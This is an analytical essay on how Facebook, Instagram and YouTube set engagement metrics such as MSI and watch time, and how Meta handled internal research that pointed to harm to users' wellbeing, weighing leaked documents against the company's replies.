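Most of the internal evidence comes from the Facebook Papers, more than 1,300 documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, shared in 2021. Her lawyers disclosed them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and gave Congress redacted copies, which journalists then obtained. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, began publishing reviewed copies in 2022. A searchable archive at Harvard opened to the public in October 2023, according to The Journalist's Resource.

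Haugen was making a case against Facebook. According to Gizmodo Australia, her lawyers told the commission that Zuckerberg had misled investors when he announced the move to MSI. The papers also mix finished studies with proposals and passing remarks on message boards, and they don't always record what managers decided or why. *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021) is the company's reply to the newspaper's series, which also covered Instagram's research on teenagers. Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the Journal of cherry-picking quotes. He argued that declining some of a researcher's ideas is different from ignoring research, because the drawbacks of some fixes outweigh their benefits. Readers also can't tell from a collection of warnings that came true how many others did not.

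### Setting the weights in a month

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 in which Facebook staff explained how they had built the metric. The company had settled on the new goal in November and wanted a formula by the end of the year, little more than a month later. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the form of the interaction.

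Staff also drew on experiments in which Facebook had given some posts slightly more likes or comments than usual. They used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving such feedback. The weights therefore reflected both what people called meaningful and what kept them posting. Posting was the kind of engagement that Facebook was losing, so a heavy weight on comments could help with that problem whether or not the comments benefited anyone.

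For the first half of 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point. A reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry" got 5, as did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare got 30, and a comment of five different words generally qualified. (For event invitations, Metz gives 15 points for a reply, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply and 30 for an RSVP.) Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

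These numbers seem inconsistent with the survey, which found that closeness mattered more than the form of the interaction. A long comment gets 30 times as many points as a like, but an interaction between members of the same group gets less than twice as many as one between strangers.

In an invented example, a friend's photo of her garden and a post attacking a politician each draw 80 interactions. All the interactions on the photo come from friends, and all those on the attack come from strangers. The example counts friends' interactions in full because the news reports give no multiplier for them.

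| Interaction | Points each | Garden photo: number | Garden photo: points | Political attack: number | Political attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 66 | 66 | 10 | 10 |
| "Love" or "angry" reactions | 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 | 120 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Significant reshares | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 300 |
| Total | | 80 | 236 | 80 | 1,610 |
| After closeness | | | 236 | | 483 |

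The attack scores twice as high as the photo even after the discount for strangers. A five-word comment earns 30 points whether it is kind or insulting, so a post that starts a long quarrel scores very high. When ranking posts, Facebook's software had to predict interactions before they happened, but accurate predictions would still favour the attack.

### What staff heard back

In late 2017, at least one employee anticipated that counting each reaction as five likes might fill the feed with controversy and raised the question on an internal message board, according to a news report that Canal Meio reproduced. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, the employee wrote, while a headline about a political brawl would draw angry-face reactions and spread further. Colleagues agreed that this was possible but said the company was working hard not to promote engagement bait.

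MSI worked by the company's usual measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. One memo also recorded a benefit closer to the original aim, because users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

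People who made posts for a living then complained. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official that autumn. A BuzzFeed list about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while articles on self-care and animals spread poorly. Peretti had a reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and domains. That analysis, which Metz describes, shows that negative comments and clicks go together, but not that MSI caused either.

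Political parties reported similar effects. According to an April 2019 report by Facebook researchers, one Polish party's social media team blamed the new ranking for a rise in its negative posts, which it estimated had gone from half to 80% of the total. Parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and blaming an algorithm is convenient. But the parties were also admitting to conduct that made them look bad, which makes their accounts more believable.

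However, anger was already growing before MSI. Nieman Lab (2018) reported that "angry" reactions to posts by members of the US Congress rose throughout 2017, and by December made up 9% of reactions to the average Democrat's posts and 13% for the average Republican's. The new ranking probably strengthened an existing incentive. If the parties were right, Goodhart's law now affected what people wrote as well as which posts the software chose.

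Facebook moved faster when MSI reduced use. In April 2018, Metz reports, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it would mix MSI with recommended video. A loss of users is easier to detect than a coarser political debate, but staff also tended to judge ranking by how much people used Facebook. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?". Its author answered "probably", but wrote that even asking felt slightly blasphemous. The evidence in favour was that usage dropped wherever Facebook turned ranking off.

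### Three cuts to the angry face

The longest recorded argument was about how much weight to give the angry emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how that weight changed.

| Date | Value of "angry", in likes | Treatment of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | The same |
| 2018 | 4 | The same |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | The same |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" worth 2 |

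In April 2019, an employee wrote that politicians were using angry reactions as a weapon, though he and his colleagues acknowledged they had little evidence yet. By November, a study had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content than on other political and health posts. Since July, staff had been circulating a proposal to count some reactions as a single like or not at all, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. One employee later explained that "the voice of caution won out" because the company was wary of valuing some emotions above others.

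There was a serious reason to give the angry reaction the same weight as the others. Some staff pointed out that anger may be essential to protests against corrupt governments, and Reason magazine later made a similar point about videos of police abuse. But equal weighting was also a judgment, because it treated an angry face as a sign that the user wanted more of the same. In December 2019, a researcher noted that Zuckerberg had once told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use the angry face, while the software was counting it as four likes.

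Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. In July 2020, according to Metz, staff proposing new weights asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for the angry reaction would be easier to defend in public, and chose 0. After the change, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active on Facebook. Facebook could apparently have made this change earlier without losing much engagement.

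The angry emoji may have mattered less than the attention it got would suggest. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused *The Washington Post*, where Merrill and Oremus published their article, of misinforming readers about how Facebook weighted reactions. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so with equal weights, "love" contributed about 25 times as many points. For the invented posts above, setting the weight of "angry" to zero lowers the political attack's score only from 483 to 453, because most of its points come from comments. If real divisive posts get a similar mix of interactions, Facebook rewarded conflict more through the weights on comments and reshares than through the weight on "angry".

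### A fix that had to protect the metric

Reshares were harder to fix because the company wanted people to share. Researchers had written in internal memos that misinformation and toxic and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Later work focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking that moved a post up if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020.

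Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. She wrote in a memo about the meeting that he was open to testing it but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI to make the feed better for people, and now used it as a guardrail metric that could block a change with the same purpose. This looks like surrogation, though someone else's short summary isn't enough to establish what Zuckerberg was thinking. He may have believed that the lost comments and shares were a real loss to users. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for such topics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

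### Facebook's defence

A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since the feed had already used likes, comments and shares. She said that MSI drew on a significant amount of internal and external research, and that Facebook had tested three strengths of the formula before launch. The leaked papers support part of this account, since they include the large survey on weights and later surveys meant to check the metric, one of which used a holdout from 2018.

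Tests of this kind could still miss the main problem. A publisher or party has little reason to change what it posts while only a small share of its audience sees the new feed, so it adapts after the launch, when everyone sees it. The company could therefore have tested MSI carefully and in good faith and still been surprised. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, gave Hagey and Horwitz a similar explanation, saying the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

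In an October 2021 note that appears in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*, Zuckerberg argued that Facebook made the change knowing people would spend less time on it, which a company putting profit first would not do. This shows that Facebook was willing to give up some time, but he had said in 2018 that the kind of time that remained earned more. It is also unclear how much time the company lost. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell as predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 internal note according to which MSI had increased revenue, daily use and time spent viewing the feed during 2018.

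### How active and passive use have fared since

Later research has cast doubt on the distinction that Facebook started from. In *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, Valkenburg and her co-authors reviewed 40 survey studies, which defined active and passive use in 36 different ways. Most of the studies did not support the claim that active use goes with higher wellbeing and passive use with lower. The review suggests that both categories may be too coarse, and that researchers should look at a post's content, sender and recipient.

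Godard and Holtzman (2023), in *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*, combined 141 studies with about 145,000 participants. Most of the correlations were below 0.10, so the type of use explained less than 1% of the variation in the outcome. Passive use was associated with worse emotional outcomes in general settings, but not in social media groups. *Does imitating the "hand-gesture dance" on social media reduce anxiety?* cites a more favourable meta-analysis of 78 studies, in which active use was associated with several signs of higher wellbeing. *Social media use and well-being* (2022), a review of earlier reviews, found that meta-analyses disagreed about both active and passive use.

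The hypothesis was reasonable in 2017 and may still be true of some people and some conversations. But MSI could have gone wrong even if the hypothesis had proved correct, because the formula also gave points for quarrels between strangers, which the original studies had not shown to be beneficial.

Facebook later moved back towards the kind of use its researchers had warned about. By October 2022, people spent more than half their time on the Facebook app watching videos, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend* (2022), and the company planned to show them more posts from accounts they did not follow. Zuckerberg said that most new social interaction between friends had moved to private messages.

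## What did Meta do when its own studies pointed to harm?

The disputes over MSI were mostly about which posts people saw. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, also employed psychologists and other researchers to study how its apps made people feel, and some of their findings pointed to harm. These studies tested the belief that using the apps is good for people more directly than complaints about angry posts did.

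Much of the evidence comes from people in conflict with Meta. The main sources are Haugen's leak and a court filing, *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), in which US school districts suing Meta and other firms quoted many more internal slides and messages. The districts' lawyers chose the quotations, and the quoted documents were not yet public when Insurance Journal reported on the filing. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

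### One in three girls, or 11 issues out of 12

In November 2019, Instagram researchers shared the results of a survey of about 22,000 users. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of their slides that the company released with its own comments in 2021, describes the survey's method. Each person was asked whether they had experienced any of six problems in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. The six were picked at random from a longer list. People who reported at least one then answered questions about a single problem, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

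The Wall Street Journal (2021) made famous a slide with the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The figure covered only girls who had reported a problem with body image in the past month, not all teenage girls. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021), who was Facebook's head of research, wrote that the newspaper had left out the good news. On the slide's 11 issues other than body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

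| Problem reported by teenage girls | Instagram made it better | No impact | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

A score of 11 to 1 gives every issue the same weight, regardless of how many girls have it or how serious it is. It also offsets some girls' harm against other girls' benefit. Suppose 1,000 girls are troubled by sadness and another 1,000 by their body image. At the rates in the table, 790 of them would say Instagram helped and 415 would say it hurt. More girls would report help than harm, but the 415 gain nothing from the other girls' relief. To help them, a team would need to know who they were and what they had been looking at. The table also doesn't show how bad the harm was, because the researchers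 merged "a little worse" with "a lot worse".

The two sides often described almost the same result in different words. The school districts' lawyers cite an internal finding that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Raychoudhury reported that eight in ten American teenagers said it made them feel better or had no effect. The Journal reported that, among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed. Both sets of figures are accurate. The survey covered roughly 2,600 teenagers, so 1% is about 26 people.

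The company's objections to the method are stronger. The survey assigned people to different questions at random, so fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the one about body image. Even in a random sample of 150, a result of 32.5% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. The gap between the girls who said "worse" and those who said "better" could also be due to chance. It is also hard for people to judge how Instagram has affected their mood.

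These weaknesses apply equally to the answers that favoured Instagram. If a girl can't tell whether Instagram worsened her feelings about her body, she probably can't tell whether it eased her loneliness either. Facebook acknowledged in its notes that the favourable answers were not causal evidence and "should not be over-interpreted, but they should not be ignored". Yet Raychoudhury's public reply opened with the count of 11 issues out of 12. That looks like uneven scrutiny, although a company answering a hostile article will naturally stress what the article left out.

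Larger internal surveys also suggest that worry about appearance was common. According to the *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition*, one survey of over 50,000 Instagram users found that 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance with others' on the app. Another, of 100,000 people, found that about one in ten users often or always experienced negative social comparison there. These surveys can't show how the same people would have felt without Instagram.

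The researchers who had done the work resented the company's annotations. One testified that the notes made it sound as if she had been guessing, and another that the company was "throwing us under the bus". The districts' lawyers also quote a message whose writer understood why Facebook had to contest claims about causation in public, but asked why it was so hard internally to take responsibility for bad experiences that the company could do more to limit.

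Meta acted on some of the research. Its notes mention wellbeing guides, support for people struggling with body image and a way to report content about eating disorders. After the leak, it made a bigger concession and paused work on a version of Instagram for children because of the public reaction, as Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* reported.

### Project Daisy and the price of a like

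Instagram also tested a possible remedy. In Project Daisy, which the company announced in November 2019, users could see like counts on their own posts but not on other people's. The aim was to make posting less stressful and reduce negative social comparison. Internal documents in the Facebook Papers list a second aim, to improve the company's reputation by signalling that it cared about wellbeing.

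The test on Instagram reduced revenue by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Clicks on ads fell by 0.9%, while the number of ads people saw barely changed. Engagement fell among teenagers and overall. A 1% loss comes to $100 million a year for every $10 billion of annual revenue, and few teams would want to be responsible for it.

The change had benefits, but they were harder to measure. Users cared less about likes, and those who tried the change said it was good for them and for others. One participant was glad that nobody else would notice when a post flopped. Others missed the counts, which had helped them find popular posts. One said he might stop to read a meme with 100,000 likes that he would otherwise scroll past.

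The Wall Street Journal reported that a 2020 slide for Zuckerberg described no change in overall wellbeing from Daisy. As with most product tests of wellbeing, this is only weak evidence that Daisy had no effect. But the team had to weigh a measured loss of money against a benefit that appeared only in narrower questions about likes.

The research team tentatively recommended the change for Instagram but called the decision "a judgment call". It cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics as a reason to go ahead. The team recommended dropping Daisy on Facebook, where the company had tested it in Australia. Teenagers there had responded much as they had on Instagram, but older users cared little about likes. Since teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, a benefit to them would barely change the average across all users.

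Instagram planned to start hiding like counts in March 2020, but didn't. A later internal document included options to launch the change with more research and some adjustments, or to block it because it had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. In May 2021, Instagram offered hidden like counts as a setting that was off by default. It said some people had found hiding the counts beneficial and others had found it annoying, so it was giving users a choice.

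That is a good reason for offering a setting, but it doesn't explain the default. Users would have had the same choice if Instagram had hidden the counts by default and let them turn the counts back on. The default matters because many people never change their settings, and because some of the relief came from knowing that other people couldn't see the count. In the version Instagram launched, a teenager could hide the likes on her own posts, but she would stand out if her friends left theirs visible.

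The company may have thought that most users preferred to see likes, or that a 1% loss was too large to accept for an uncertain benefit. Both are defensible. But the documents show that revenue counted in the decision, and Instagram did not mention it in its public explanation.

### Project Mercury and the break from Facebook

In late 2019, Facebook designed a study, code-named Project Mercury, that might show cause and effect. Surveys that ask people how Instagram affects them can't do this. The study would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who didn't stop. The company planned to work with the research firm Nielsen and combine surveys with records of what people did in its apps and on their phones. Staff thought the design was much better than those of outside studies, and according to one document, everyone involved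 had a PhD.

In the team's initial pilot, people who had stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others, according to a slide from September 2020. The company then halted the study, saying internally that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. (After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* dates the project to 2019 and Insurance Journal dates it to 2020, probably because of the gap between the study's design and its results.)

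Some staff weren't convinced. Clegg asked whether media conditioning could really explain the whole effect. One researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that if the results were bad and the company didn't publish them, a leak would lead people to compare it to tobacco firms that had hidden what they knew about cigarettes. These remarks come from the *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition*, which gives the direction of the pilot's results but not their size.

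Meta maintains that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Firstpost reports that Stone issued several statements challenging the research, and the company argues that the pilot failed to overcome expectation effects. This is a serious objection because there is no placebo for quitting Facebook. Participants who quit know it, and those who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because only one group makes the change that it expects to help.

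Researchers outside the company have found effects in the same direction. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found that people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections reported higher wellbeing. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain this lower use, since it is behaviour rather than a survey answer, but a broken habit or a belief that Facebook is harmful could.

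In the largest experiment to date, run before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who deactivated for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd.

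Since both groups had agreed to quit for at least a week, the results can't simply reflect a difference between people who were willing to take a break and people who weren't. But those who were still off the platform at the end could have expected to feel better. Exploratory results suggested that people over 35 drove the Facebook effect and women under 25 drove the Instagram effect. General media hostility to the company wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, although different groups may have heard different warnings, and subgroup results are often unreliable. Northeastern Global News also notes that the study relied on self-reports and that dropout was uneven between the groups.

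People read the same numbers very differently. Reason concluded that the study, with almost 20,000 Facebook users and over 15,000 Instagram users, found little evidence that social media hurts people. After Babel, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter, argues that Mercury confirms what academics have found. It cites a 2025 meta-analysis of studies in which people reduced their use for a sustained period and improved by an average of about 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 59th percentile. The large experiment deserves more weight for Facebook and Instagram, partly because small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking. It found that quitting helps the average adult only slightly, though the effects could be larger for some people.

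The outside experiments make it less likely that Mercury's result was a fluke, but they can't rule out Meta's explanation because they share the same bias, which repetition doesn't remove. Meta could have tested for the bias in its own study, for example by asking participants beforehand how they expected to feel and checking whether those who expected no benefit also improved. It treated the objection as a reason to stop when it was a reason to improve the full study.

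Staff sometimes accepted this sort of evidence. In December 2020, three months after the Mercury slide, a member of the company's core data science team listed reasons to worry about people's self-control, including an experiment in which a month without Facebook had improved self-reported wellbeing. If media coverage made Mercury's results worthless, it should have cast similar doubt on that experiment.

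Meta's participation in the 2020 election experiment counts against the idea that it simply wanted not to know. Meta helped with this study, which academics would publish, while stopping a smaller one it controlled. Eight of the paper's 27 authors were Meta researchers. The project was mainly about politics, but it also measured emotions, and its results could have been much worse for the company.

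The school districts also contrast the pilot with Facebook's answers to the US Senate in December 2020. Senators asked whether the company could determine if greater use among teenage girls correlated with more signs of depression, and it answered no. In the Mercury pilot, people stopped using Facebook for a week, so its results alone couldn't have settled the question about teenage girls. But a correlation is much easier to establish than a cause, and the company already had surveys of teenagers and detailed records of use.

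### Half of users, or a few views in ten thousand

Meta's public reports on harmful content were far more reassuring than its surveys. In 2021, Instagram staff surveyed 237,923 users for the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), and 51.6% reported at least one bad experience in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant to work on wellbeing at Instagram, brought the survey to public attention in Senate testimony in 2023.

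Meta's regular reports instead gave prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. For bullying on Instagram, Meta published a figure of around 0.05% at that time, or 5 views in 10,000. Both numbers could be right, even though they seem to conflict.

The first reason is that people see a lot of posts. If a share *p* of views breaks the rules and someone sees *n* posts in a week, then, treating each view as independent:

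chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Someone who looks at 200 posts a day sees 1,400 in a week. If *p* is 0.05%, she has a 50% chance of seeing at least one that breaks the rules. At 50 posts a day, the chance is 16%. In practice, these posts cluster, so fewer people see any, but each of them sees more.

The survey also combined many kinds of bad experience, while Meta published prevalence separately for each type of violation. If ten kinds of experience each independently affected 7% of users in a week, 52% of users would have at least one.

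Finally, a rude comment or an unwanted advance in a private message can be a bad experience without breaking any rule, so it may never appear in an estimate of rule-breaking views. Prevalence is a sensible way to judge how well a company enforces its rules, but parents would learn much more from the survey about what is likely to happen to their child this week.

Meta responded to Béjar's testimony by saying that surveys of people's perceptions were one part of its safety work and had led to features such as warnings on hurtful comments. In its notes on the 2019 survey, Facebook had raised objections that also apply to BEEF, including that answers are subjective and that people who respond may differ from those who don't. If people who had just had a bad experience were twice as likely to answer, the true share would be 35% rather than 51.6%. If they were three times as likely, it would be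 26%, which is about half the reported figure but still about a quarter of users in a single week.

The objection about causation is weaker here because people can more easily say whether someone insulted them last week than whether Instagram made them depressed. The company also had earlier warning of the pattern. It surveyed 30,000 Instagram users in May 2019 and again that October, and its researchers concluded that the perceived reach of negative experiences was "quite high". Teenagers reported significantly more negative experiences than adults in 11 of 18 areas.

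A choice of definition also affected what Facebook published about compulsive use. In 2018, its researchers surveyed 20,000 American users and, according to an email to Zuckerberg quoted in the *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition*, found that 3.1% had severe "problematic use" and 55% had a mild form. The published research gave 3.1% as an "upper bound" on the share of American users with problematic use. That may be fair under a strict definition that requires both a loss of control and serious effects on someone's life, but readers couldn't tell from it that a milder form might be common. In 2019, researchers revised the questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries, and put problematic use at 12.5%. The districts' lawyers say Meta never published that result.

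### Lawyers in the research process

After Haugen's leak, staff knew that a slide written for colleagues could end up in a newspaper or in court. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years and studied users of its virtual reality products, told the Senate in 2025 that the company responded to the leak by tightening legal control of research. He was one of six current and former employees who gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents.

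*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* contains Sattizahn's written answers to senators. He says that lawyers reviewed research at every stage on subjects Meta considered sensitive, including harm to children and emotional harm. They told him that some studies were impossible because having the data would be risky for Meta. By his account, they also asked for changes that would make the data less incriminating, ruled out certain analyses and decided who could see the results. He says lawyers edited the findings in nearly every report he published after the 2021 leak.

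One of Sattizahn's studies had found that virtual reality could cause emotional and psychological harm, particularly to women. Afterwards, according to Sattizahn, a company lawyer told him to remove all survey questions about emotions or psychological wellbeing. When he objected that this would prevent the team from learning how to stop the harm, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." If his account is accurate, this is an unusually clear example of strategic ignorance, because the company already had a worrying result, could easily have asked further questions, and stopped its researchers from doing so for legal reasons.

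Meta denies that its lawyers approve or reject research projects or edit results. It says it has approved almost 180 studies on safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022, and a spokeswoman said the disclosure had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Sattizahn replies that he and his fellow whistleblowers did many of those studies, under the restrictions they describe. The number of studies doesn't show whether the research was restricted, because a company could approve 180 studies and still remove the most revealing questions from each.

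Researchers heard in an interview about an adult's sexual approaches to a child under 13, and Meta erased the record. The company says privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn says the rule didn't apply, because the researchers had neither interviewed the child nor collected identifying details, and the mother had consented. His account matters because he describes lawyers objecting to what the company might learn. Legal review alone would prove little, since companies have good reasons to involve lawyers in research on children.

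Other records only partly fit his description. The school districts' lawyers report that in 2023, "following resolution of a senior leadership-level legal escalation", Meta began a study of 4,000 American teenagers over a school year. A colleague preferred not to give it a cute acronym because that would make it sound more interesting if it leaked. Both details suggest that people at Meta worried about legal and public exposure. But the study went ahead and included awkward questions. Of the teenagers on Instagram, 37% reported using it without paying much attention, and 28% reported difficulty controlling their use. Meta also surveyed over 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022 and 60,000 users in 12 countries in 2023. These studies suggest that Meta was still willing to learn something, although the districts' lawyers say it didn't publish the results for teenagers.

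The law creates part of this incentive, because a company that studies harm produces documents its opponents can use against it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which let claims by 29 states go forward, repeatedly cites research and messages by Meta's own staff. Courts need such evidence, but using it gives other companies a reason to avoid collecting it.

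### Thirty-one studies and the ones nobody has seen

The broadest collection of this research is MetasInternalResearch.org, a website After Babel introduced in early 2026. It lists 31 studies that Meta conducted between 2018 and 2024, including surveys, interviews, experiments and reviews of academic work. Its compilers argue that the studies are consistent with outside research and show that social media is not safe for children.

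The site's compilers say they gathered what whistleblowers and litigation have made public, and had to piece together many of the studies from descriptions scattered across long legal briefs. For those studies, readers see the findings that a plaintiff's lawyer chose to quote, often without the questionnaire, the full results or the researchers' caveats. The compilers favour raising the minimum age for social media to 16, and included only studies that bear on whether the product is safe for children.

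As with the Facebook Papers, the agreement among these studies is less impressive than it looks, because people would seldom leak a study that found no harm. Meta says it has approved almost 180 virtual reality studies, so the 31 are probably a small part of its research. The collection can show that researchers repeatedly warned the company about particular harms, but not how often its research found harm, because only Meta knows how many studies it ran and what the others found.

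## On what grounds did video and advertising firms treat use as benefit?

Facebook justified MSI with research on loneliness and depression. YouTube, TikTok and the companies that sell advertising mostly relied on the simpler arguments that people watch what they value and can stop when they choose, and that a relevant advertisement is useful to the person who sees it. Each argument is true often enough for a sincere person to believe it.

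### The tennis fan and the bow tie

Before 2012, YouTube's software favoured videos that drew clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and pictures. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who has worked on the company's recommendations since 2011, describes the problem in a post on YouTube's blog. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on one promising video after another, and each click counts as a view even though the video only shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match.

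Corby-Tuech's *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* recounts that Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders in September 2011 to propose that, all else being equal, they should aim to increase watch time. John Doerr, an early investor in Google, tells the story in *Measure What Matters* (2018), partly in Goodrow's own words. Goodrow used to ask colleagues to imagine two videos on how to tie a bow tie. One teaches the knot in a minute, while the other lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not teach viewers the knot. Colleagues accustomed to Google's search engine would put the short one first. Goodrow preferred the long one, because he thought viewers were "by definition" happier watching several minutes of it than all of the short one.

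A survey could have tested that claim but not a definition, which can't be wrong. Someone who wants to be entertained may well prefer the long video with the jokes, but someone who is late for a wedding won't, and watch time favours the long video for both. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this is one way the most engaging content can differ from the best.

Still, watch time was probably a real improvement on clicks, since a person who leaves after four seconds has usually not found what she wanted. YouTube also accepted an immediate 20% fall in views when it added watch time to its recommendations in 2012. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told creators that more watching by viewers "signals to us that they're happier with the content" and would give creators more opportunities to earn revenue. The evidence showed that minutes were a better guide than clicks, but not that another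 hour a day would be good for someone who already watched for three.

### A billion hours a day

YouTube then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. (MediaPost dates the goal to 2012, while *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) dates it to 2013.) Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, thought such a clear and measurable goal would energize people. Doerr stressed in an Intercontinental Exchange podcast that the goal was "not revenues, not ads". But YouTube sells advertising around its videos, so more viewing generally gave it more ad space to sell.

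Goodrow recalls in Doerr's book that his team looked for changes that would add as little as 0.2% to watch time. A hundred such gains compound to about 22%. Nobody could have detected what any one of them did to viewers' lives, so the team could track watch time precisely but had almost no way to measure whether increasing it was still a good goal.

The team sometimes put viewers ahead of watch time. In the book, Goodrow says that the team stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos, and that watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks. They kept the change anyway, and watch time later recovered and rose. YouTube's blog reports a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months from what appears to be the same change. An ordinary two-week test would have counted against the change. The team deserves credit for keeping it, though they may also have concluded from it that whatever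 is good for viewers eventually raises watch time.

### Minutes that viewers rate highly

Goodrow came to see a problem with watch time. He writes on the blog that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and that YouTube doesn't want viewers to regret the time they spend. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube says it changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". Arab News reported another update that used a large user survey to find videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. Goodrow and his colleague Jim McFadden said they wanted to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired programmes.

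The resulting metric is "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their viewing time as valued only if they give four or five. Software predicts how everyone else would rate the video, and staff test the predictions against ratings withheld from the software.

This is a serious attempt to fix the problem, but the metric is still measured in minutes. Suppose 60% of viewers would rate a 10-minute video highly and 30% would rate a 30-minute video highly. If everyone watches to the end, the short video averages 6 valued minutes per viewer and the long one averages 9. A team that maximized the total would promote the long video, even though most viewers did not rate it highly. A viewer can also give four stars to every video she watches in an evening and still wish she had gone to bed earlier.

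The weight YouTube gives to satisfaction matters as much as how it measures satisfaction. Mozilla, which has long campaigned on YouTube's recommendations, argues that the platform still puts engagement ahead of wellbeing, and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers. The paper describes software that predicts both engagement and satisfaction, then combines the predictions using weights that engineers tune by hand. Neither the paper nor the blog gives the weights. Participants in Mozilla's research also described watching videos they did not want YouTube to recommend again, including guilty pleasures and clickbait.

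### What YouTube's staff wrote and said under oath

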